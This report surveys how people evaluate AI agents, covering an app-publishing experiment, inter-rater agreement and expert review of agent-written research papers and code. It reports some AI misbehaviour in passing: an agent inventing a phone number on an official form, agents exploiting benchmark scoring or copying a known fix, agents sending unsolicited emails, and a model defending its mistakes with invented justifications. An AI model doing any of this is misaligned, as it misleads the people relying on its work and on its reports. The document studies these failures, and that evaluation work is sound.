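In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues published the first experiment from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already tested whether agents could write code, so the researchers were more interested in the publishing process. A developer has to obtain certificates, put a privacy policy on a public website, fill in compliance forms and deal with reviewers who may reject the app. If an agent could do all this, Apple might soon receive thousands of automated submissions.

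The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a harness for long tasks. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and an Apple developer account. The experiment would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated help any agent would have needed from help this agent should not have needed.

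The agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent made two notable errors. It could not find login details that the researchers had already given it, so somebody had to step in. It also made up a phone number on Apple's form, which nobody noticed until the researchers reviewed the logs.

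The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and the picture the agent made for the store page had obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval therefore shows only that the app met Apple's requirements, which are a lower standard than good work.

A success rate can't be estimated from this single run. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment could not show how the agent would respond to a rejection. It does establish that an agent could get an app through the process with very little help in early 2026. The researchers told Apple about the experiment four weeks before they published.

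### Help, rehearsals and costs

#### Deciding in advance what help to allow

Before the run, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They feared that without this explanation the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should. They also thought hiding the test was pointless, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and future agents may read about CRUX online. Knowing about the test does little harm when the test measures ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one, but it would be a more serious problem in a test of whether a model behaves honestly when nobody is watching.

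Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the rule could have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number, because asking for the real one might have counted against it. An agent that makes up information will score better on this measure than one that stops to ask for it. Testers who count requests for help should therefore also count the times when the agent should have asked and didn't.

#### Logging every intervention

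People had to intervene five times. They had to approve a two-factor login, because Apple blocks automated clicks on such prompts, sign in to the developer account, restart OpenClaw after a crash, and approve the app's release, as Apple's rules require. When login details were missing, a team member suggested that the agent use the details it already had, and it then found a stored access key and carried on with that.

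The researchers counted only the fifth intervention as the agent's fault. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. A company planning to use Claude with OpenClaw might count the crash as a failure of the product, which would raise the number of avoidable interventions to two. Readers can decide for themselves because the write-up describes what happened each time.

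In March 2026, Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work like a general-purpose computer. According to the summary by Kapoor and colleagues, both agents failed when they worked alone and produced solutions that exploited the scoring. One of them succeeded with human guidance. A report that mentioned only this success would have greatly overstated what the agent could do alone.

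#### Rehearsing

The researchers did two dry runs and fixed several faults in the harness that would otherwise have spoiled the real test. They stopped each run before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. For an exploratory session with a chatbot, a ten-minute trial can be enough to check that the software saves transcripts and the model has the right files.

Dry runs can also give an agent an unfair advantage if the testers keep adjusting the instructions until it succeeds, so the write-up should state how many dry runs there were and what the testers changed afterwards.

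#### Recording the cost

The experiment cost about $1,000 in model usage fees. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through, the agent changed how it did the checks without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

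The task would look expensive from the total alone and almost free from just the $25. Neither figure includes the preparation, which took about eight hours of human work and another $50. Eight hours is a lot of work for someone who wants to publish one app, but a spammer would do that work once and then submit thousands of apps.

#### Keeping and reading the logs

Kapoor and colleagues saved the agent's actions, reasoning and screenshots, and published the logs so that others could check their account. Reviewers may still miss faults, because the logs of the longest agent runs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Kapoor and colleagues now recommend that a second program watch the agent during the run and raise an alarm, because someone who reads the log a week later is too late to intervene. In AI Village, a long-running project in which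 several agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

### Hundreds of hours by one person

Most people who spend a long time with a model do so alone and for their own purposes. They may notice things that no planned experiment would reveal, but others can't rely on these findings without being able to check them.

| What the tester should provide | What it allows other people to check |
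|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and dates | Whether the finding applies to the model they use |
| Raw transcripts | Whether the fault happened as described, and what led up to it |
| Repeat runs | How often the fault occurs |
| Fresh sessions | Whether the earlier conversation caused it |
| A second tester | Whether it depends on one person's habits or judgement |

In June 2026, a news aggregator summarised a Reddit post whose author reported comparing four chatbots for 400 hours. That is ten weeks of full-time work, and the author may have learned a great deal, but a summary of a post gives readers little evidence. To rely on the comparison, they would need to know which versions the author used, whether all four chatbots received the same tasks, and whether the author judged the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The author would also need to run each chatbot several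 times in fresh conversations and have a second person grade a sample of the transcripts.

*A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) gives much more detail. Beyer, who had no previous experience of AI, used Claude Opus 4.6 for legal research on several related lawsuits. After roughly 700 hours, Beyer posted a list of 22 kinds of error on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In the post, Beyer describes several cases at length and discusses the post's weaknesses.

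Some of the cases would be very hard to find in a short test. In one, a sensor in a water-damaged building gave moisture readings of 999 before drying began, which meant only that it had reached its limit. Claude started describing these as the final readings, taken after five weeks of drying. Beyer corrected this and Claude acknowledged the correction, but it repeated the error three sessions later.

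This observation is worth testing properly. The raw transcripts would show whether the text available to Claude still included the correction when the error returned. If the correction was missing, Claude couldn't have used it, and putting the correct fact in a reference document might be enough to fix the problem. Otherwise, Claude failed to apply information it had. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by starting several new conversations with the same case files and including the correction in half of them.

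Another of Beyer's comparisons would have been more reliable with a fresh session for each request. Beyer told Claude to merge two phases of a legal filing, and it did so without objecting. When Beyer then asked whether the phases should be merged, Claude pointed out risks and recommended a compromise. Beyer concludes that a question produces more careful advice than an order. But both requests came in the same session, so the first may have affected Claude's answer to the second. Beyer reports that further trials with other prompts confirmed the pattern. To judge how strong it is, readers would need the number of trials and their transcripts.

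Beyer's post, dated April 2026, describes 82 or more sessions over three months, but Opus 4.6 came out only in February, so some of the early sessions may have used an older model. The sessions also differed greatly from Bach's. They averaged about eight hours each, based on the post's lower figure of 660 hours, and most of that time went to legal work instead of testing.

Beyer recorded only errors disruptive enough to stop work, and points out that this leaves out small or isolated mistakes. The list therefore can't show how common each kind of error is. Logging every error, even on one day in ten, would give a rough rate without interrupting the legal work too much.

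The most serious weakness is that Beyer discussed Claude's errors with Claude itself, which helped name and classify them. In Bach's team, by contrast, a manager questioned the tester after each session. Beyer reports that Claude tends to confirm its earlier work when asked to check it, and that it invents convincing justifications for its mistakes. If those findings are right, its explanations of the other errors need an independent check.

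A second tester would have trouble doing that with the current list. Beyer says that nobody has yet measured agreement between people who use it. The post also uses some letters for more than one error. "T" means repeating a mistake across sessions in the main table, but defending a mistake after the fact in one of the examples, and "K" and "R" also have two meanings each. Defending mistakes is missing from the main table, although the post counts it among the 22. Each entry needs one stable definition before anyone tests the list on another model.

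### Reviews from early access

Developers often let selected people try a new model before its release, and these testers' reviews may be the first detailed accounts of what it can do. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is a careful example. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, published it on 9 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. He quotes some of his prompts, links to some of the results and explains where he gave feedback.

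Test results are easier to interpret when the report says how many prompts they took and what the tester had to correct. From a single prompt, Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so. A website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 took several rounds. The first version was accurate but dull, the second was a childish game, and the model didn't identify either problem until Mollick pointed it out. Someone who saw only the finished website would overestimate the model's taste.

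Mollick also says where he stopped. He asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter for people who sell equipment for parks and water projects. Mollick, who regularly evaluates business plans, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced it. But he asked for a demonstration instead of letting the model trade, partly because he worried that customers would pay for something poor. The result is evidence that the model can write a good plan, but it doesn't show whether the model can run a business.

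By the standard applied to Beyer's list, the review shows what the model could do at least once for a skilled user. Readers would need the full transcripts to see how much the reviewer's feedback contributed. To judge how typical the successes were, they would also need a list of everything he tried. He found no major errors when he checked the Auden website, but he relied partly on other AI systems, so a literature scholar should examine a sample of the notes on the poems. Someone should also repeat the tasks on the public version of the model, in case it differs from the one he used.

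Some of this would be easy to do. Mollick prints the whole prompt for a short film that Fable 5.2 made on its first attempt, and he considers the film as good as a human expert's work. Anyone with access to the model can run the same prompt ten times in fresh conversations and ask a film-maker how many of the results are as good.

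## Turning session records into a list of failure types

After a few weeks of sessions, testers may have hundreds of transcripts and an impression that the model "loses track of things". To find out how often this happens, they first have to decide what counts as losing track. Several research teams have done this with grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers draw their categories from the material instead of starting with a list.

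### Reading without categories

The testers first choose which transcripts to read. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others. They also suggest looking for runs that hit a limit, runs that barely passed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. This sample can reveal kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are, because the testers picked unusual cases on purpose. They need a random sample to estimate that.

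For each transcript, the reader writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong, as *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025) recommends for long records. If an agent opens the wrong file, everything it calculates from that file will be wrong, and a reader who noted every error might count one mistake five times. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators instead noted every failure and then marked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. This rule probably suits long runs better, because agents often make small slips and correct them.

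The notes should describe behaviour that anyone can see in the transcript. "Gave a phone number that nobody had supplied" is a useful note, but "tried to hide that it didn't know the number" is a guess about a motive. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts incidents involving AI agents into 12 types, also relies on observable evidence instead of presumed intentions.

The reader then groups notes that describe the same problem. Qualitative researchers call the note-taking open coding and the grouping axial coding. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend that, where possible, one person with the final say write the notes. This avoids a lot of discussion, but the list may reflect that person's particular concerns.

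Evaluators can stop reading when new transcripts no longer produce new groups of failures, although they may still have missed rare types. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a study of agents doing scientific research, and found 45 failure patterns.

### Definitions and near-misses

Each group needs a definition, an example, and a near-miss, which is a case that looks similar but doesn't count. For the agent that made up a phone number for Apple's form, the entry might look like this:

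| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Invented detail |
| Definition | The agent states a specific fact that appears in none of its instructions, files or search results, and presents it as true |
| Example | The agent enters a made-up phone number on an official form |
| Near-miss | The agent enters an old phone number from a file it was given. The number is wrong, but it has a source, so this is a different failure |

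The near-miss is important because readers disagree mostly about borderline cases. Dubois and colleagues came across a borderline case when they sorted agents' behaviour in hacking challenges into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable. The researchers counted this as an indirect refusal and added it to the definition. Readers now know how to label such cases, but an agent that has misjudged a challenge will also count as refusing.

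### Checking the definitions with a second reader

A second person then applies the definitions to a set of transcripts without seeing the first reader's labels. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents, the second annotator received the agent's actions, the correct solution and the definitions, but no earlier labels.

The usual measure of how well the two readers agree is Cohen's kappa:

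kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each marked the same number of transcripts as before but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers check 100 transcripts for one type of failure:

| | Second reader: failure | Second reader: no failure | Total |
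|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: failure | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reader: no failure | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.85. By chance, they would both mark a failure in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the transcripts and both mark none in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

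Researchers commonly call kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect". These labels can mislead because kappa depends on how finely the list divides the failures. In *Coherence Collapse*, kappa was 0.80 with three broad categories, but 0.71 and 0.68 with finer ones. A team should therefore report kappa for the categories it bases its conclusions on.

Agreement is also harder to judge when a failure is rare, because two readers can agree on most transcripts just by leaving them unmarked. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the labels for one type matched in 94% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.32. This can happen if, for example, two readers each mark five transcripts out of 100 and have only two in common. They agree on 94 transcripts, but neither marked 92 of those, and kappa is 0.37.

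*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) deals with this by adding a version of kappa that adjusts for rarity. For a yes-or-no label, the adjusted figure is twice the observed agreement minus 1, which would be 0.88 here. That seems too high for two readers who agreed on only two of the eight transcripts that either of them marked. Reporting "two of eight" alongside kappa would be clearer.

#### What to fix when kappa is low

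A low kappa usually means that the definitions need work, and the disagreements show where. In the worked example, the readers should go through the 15 transcripts that only one of them marked. If one reader marks far more failures than the other, the definition may not specify how serious an error has to be. If one reader often assigns a failure to one type and the other reader assigns it to a second, the team should merge the two types or add a near-miss that separates them. Sometimes one reader overlooked the failure, in which case the definition may be fine and the reader needs more time.

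*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4 in its pilot, which it attributes largely to ambiguous borderline cases and differing interpretations of the finest categories. Once these were settled, agreement between people on the type of failure was 0.65 for one set of records and 0.72 for the other.

Fei and colleagues needed five rounds of labelling and revision before three experts reached an agreement score of 0.85 on a sample of 50 transcripts. If the experts relabelled the same 50 each time, some of the improvement may have come from remembering their discussions. Using new transcripts in the last round would rule this out.

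Some types remain hard to label even after revision. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts labelled 330 cases in which several AI agents discussed a medical problem. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for cases where a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view, but 0.65 for reasoning "distorted by authority bias", which requires a judgement about why the agents reached their conclusion. Fei and colleagues had similar trouble with failures that leave no concrete evidence, such as a contradictory file, and treat them as less certain.

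### Criteria drift and freezing the list

Readers may also change their standards as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine language-model practitioners use a tool for grading a model's answers. Nearly all of them worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which a model had to pick out named entities, such as the brand Nike, from 100 tweets.

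Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun at first, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also gave some answers a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grading doesn't prove that a reader's standards have stayed the same.

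Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they have graded some output. Their study of nine people, in sessions of about an hour, is weak evidence of how common it is for criteria to drift, and criteria might drift less when people grade work they know well. But the Remote Labor Index describes a similar experience with its rubrics.

Adding a criterion usually improves the list, as long as the reader checks the earlier transcripts for it. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that does this check each time the reader notes a new pattern. Loosening a criterion is riskier, because the reader may be lowering the standard to whatever the model can manage. To detect this, a colleague can slip some early transcripts back into the pile without their labels and see whether the reader gives the same verdict.

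The definitions of the failure types have to be final before the failures are counted. Otherwise a failure may seem to become more common only because its definition became broader. The annotators in *AgentRx* froze their definitions, labelled the remaining transcripts, and then relabelled the earlier ones under the final version. If a new kind of failure turns up after that, readers can file it under "other" until the next revision.

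### When the fault is in the test

Readers sometimes find that a supposed failure was a correct answer. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor and the other researchers who run it announced new results for Claude Opus 4.5 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

| Harness | Grading | Score |
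|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's standard harness | Automatic | 42% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 78% |
| Claude Code | Automatic, then corrected by hand | 95% |

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had found that the model did much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. He also noticed that the automatic grader was rejecting valid answers. Carlini works for the company that makes the model, so it matters that Kapoor's team checked his findings. They read the model's answers to eight affected tasks and judged all of them correct. They also removed a ninth task because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

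Some of the errors arose because the researchers had run each task three times themselves and accepted only answers within the range they would expect from the variation between those runs. When all three results were identical, the range shrank to a single number, and a rounding difference counted as a mistake. Other errors arose because a task had more than one reasonable interpretation. Nobody had noticed these problems when the best agents scored about 20%, because weak agents rarely got far enough to produce a correct answer in an unexpected way.

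However, rereading only the failures can raise a score but not lower it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the successes as well. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as reading the answer from a file that was already there. Their corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 90% on it, which isn't directly comparable with the 95% because the tasks changed.

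Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures by cause. The agent calculated the wrong thing in 18 of them, 14 of which occurred in the benchmark's standard harness. All six failures to install the necessary software occurred in another harness, OpenCode. The developers of the two harnesses therefore have different problems to fix, which an overall score would not show. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for every benchmark, because failures unrelated to the ability being tested are a reason to change the test.

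### Using a model to search transcripts

Some runs are too long to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper and generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work it had delegated to other agents. The paper's tool uses language models to label the stages of the work, arranges the labels on a timeline, and links each one to the transcript so that a person can check it. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing, but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses.

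A keyword search takes less work but misses many cases. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found that models often refused in other words. They then gave a language model their four definitions, and its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time, though refusals are fairly easy to recognise.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the harder task of searching transcripts for four kinds of flaw in the benchmarks themselves, and compared the results with human reviewers' verdicts. In the table, "caught" is the estimated share of flawed transcripts that the model flagged, and "confirmed" is the share of its flags that the reviewers accepted.

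| Flaw | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: confirmed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Tools were broken | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Many false alarms occurred because the models lacked context. For example, CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software uninstalled, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool. But the models also found problems that a person reading a random sample would probably have missed. In one SWE-bench Verified task, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

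These percentages are rough because the reviewers confirmed few cases of some flaws. The reviewers could also see the models' verdicts while grading, which may have made them more likely to agree with them. Newer models would probably do better, and instructions written for one particular benchmark might also help.

A model that reads only the transcript can also miss failures that are visible in the agent's files, such as a reported result that the agent's own code doesn't produce. Fei and colleagues found that a single call to a model, given only the transcript, identified 63.5% of the failure patterns that experts had found, while a reviewing agent that could open the files and run the code identified 80.7%. The reviewing agent also had a more structured rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

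Before relying on a model's labels, a team should check them separately for each failure type. In *CooperBench* (2026), human experts agreed with a model's labels on 48 of 50 transcripts. Overall agreement was good, but a failure type that occurs in 2% of transcripts would appear only about once in a sample of that size. The choice of model also matters. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) switched to Claude Opus 4.6 after many revisions of the instructions failed to make a weaker model find subtle inconsistencies reliably.

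Using several models and checking that they agree doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to improve rubrics, without human labels, by clarifying the criteria on which five LLM judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people didn't increase. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that analysts can choose the model, the rubric and the unit of analysis, and that a series of reasonable choices may lead to a result nobody else can reproduce.

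Opinions differ on whether models should help create the list. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used several models for open coding because their different tendencies might broaden the range of categories. Husain advises building the list from human review instead of asking a model to invent one. A team could test this by having a person and a model separately list the failure types in the same 50 transcripts, then comparing the lists.

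However the team makes its list, people should read a random sample of the transcripts the model did not flag, as well as those it did. If they read only the flagged ones, they will find the model's false alarms but not the failures it missed.

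## What experts find in finished work

An agent can take reasonable steps and still produce work that nobody in the field would accept. It may run its experiments correctly but on data unsuited to the question, or fix a bug in a way that makes the program harder to maintain. Searching the transcript for errors won't necessarily reveal these problems, so someone who knows the field has to read the finished work and judge whether it is good.

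CRUX, the project that had an agent publish an iPhone app, later tested agents on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a "shadow evaluation", in which they gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

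### How the shadow evaluations worked

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but an acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that got in. People who have spent months on a question can judge an answer in more depth, and an agent can't copy any of their findings that aren't online yet.

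One of the questions, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, from a group that includes researchers at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. TabPFN can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

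The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model usage, extra credit for graphics processors, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent, a second copy of the model that received only the finished paper and a review form. The researchers also patched a fault in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were hard to follow.

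| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The OpenClaw fault was the only technical problem they couldn't solve. The agents' technical success surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

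The problems were in the agents' conclusions. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and claimed that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent recommended a different alarm instead, which Nguyen recognised as an existing method or part of one. The alarm also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 against 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

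In the Personas paper, the agent trained models on text that displayed a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on formal text will use more formal words whether or not anything deeper about its persona has changed. The agent also appeared to have picked its five main traits by hand, and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten.

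### Five recurring failures

The reviewers could see weak data and unsupported conclusions in the papers, but not how the agents had produced them. The research team therefore spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs and found five types of failure, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team.

#### Poor judgment of what is publishable

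Both agents started with ambitious ideas, tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the results were poor. The TabPFN agent artificially altered real tables, and didn't use data that had changed in the real world until some of its final experiments. A negative result from a weak experiment is little reason to drop an idea. If an idea works but the experiment has only a 30% chance of showing it, the agent will wrongly discard it 70% of the time. Both agents still presented these failures as their main findings.

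The agents' own reviews were also too lenient. Most gave a "weak reject", which may have led the agents to treat small revisions as enough.

#### Uncreative responses to design flaws

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and described the Personas traits as "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". A researcher given this criticism might choose the traits from an established theory of personality, as Africa suggested, but the agents mostly responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

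Both agents also handled disagreement between reviewers badly. One of the outside tools was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

#### Poor backtracking

The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it changed the goal, arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. It could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but agents in these runs rarely did this.

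The test's design may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report finding nothing worth publishing.

#### Poor awareness of resources

The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. It had seen some positive results from the first method it tried, and it never tested the other two on its list. It spent just over a third of its model budget in total, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One of the agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

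Both agents could check their remaining time and money at any point, and often did. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and don't account for their own ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

#### Instruction drift

The agents acknowledged their instructions early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. On a run of several days, the harness has to condense earlier material to make room for new text, which can make an agent less likely to follow its instructions.

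The labels for these failures are partly interpretation. Some of the researchers' coauthors think the problem was less a lack of creativity than "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents settled on a conclusion and could no longer make good use of criticism. Outsiders can judge from the agent's logs for the Personas run, because that paper is now public. The detailed logs for TabPFN can't be released until that paper is public too.

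### A second model, and what two cases can show

OpenClaw might have caused some of the failures. A fault in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. The researchers therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, with the same limits on time and money.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and returned a draft with badly formatted figures. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It improved on Claude in one respect, by finding a dataset that had changed in the real world. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the problems, though it covers only one of the two questions.

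Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. The low scores are more informative than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

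The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa noted, in a comment meant to stay out of the formal review, that the agent had missed the point of the original paper. The criticism may be fair, but an outside reviewer wouldn't have made it. Nguyen's main objection, that a few failed attempts don't prove something is impossible, is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on which method the reviewer prefers. Both judgments would be more convincing if another researcher had spent six days on the same question and the reviewers had graded that paper and the agent's without knowing which was which. The comparison would also show how much a person can achieve in six days, whereas the original authors had months.

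Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They also could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Agents can still contribute substantially to AI research, and they do much better when somebody can state in advance what counts as success. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, working on measurable failures such as deception, found a training method that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, although they fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. *AI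 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. Agents could speed up a laboratory this much while people still choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

### Code that passes its tests

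Software should be easier to judge than research, because programmers can test it. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified grades a patch with two sets of tests: those that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and those that already pass and should keep passing. These tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. Suppose a program crashes on dates before 1900, and the test uses a date in 1899. A patch that handles the 1890s but still crashes on dates in 1750 will pass.

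METR has compared tests with human review twice. In the first comparison, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge.

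| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Apart from faults in the main functionality, the patches that passed the tests had about as many faults as those that failed. With only four passing patches the comparison is weak, but it suggests that passing the tests is a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Such a patch could still save a developer time, depending on how long it takes to find the faults.

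The maintainers in METR (2026) were less severe, and would have merged about half of the passing patches after the correction for their inconsistency. The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR's staff | Four maintainers, who did not know who wrote each patch |
| Tasks | 18 | 95 |
| AI models | 1 | 5 |
| Average size of the human solution | More than 500 lines | About 17 lines |
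| Test-passing AI patches reviewed | 4 | 265 |
| Did a patch need its own tests? | Yes | No |

Task size is probably the most important difference, because a long patch has more chances to break a project's conventions. The rule about tests matters less than it seems, because every patch in the 2025 study had at least three of the five faults and would still have had at least two if the reviewers had ignored missing tests.

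The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that many of the maintainers' rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed the tests without solving the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

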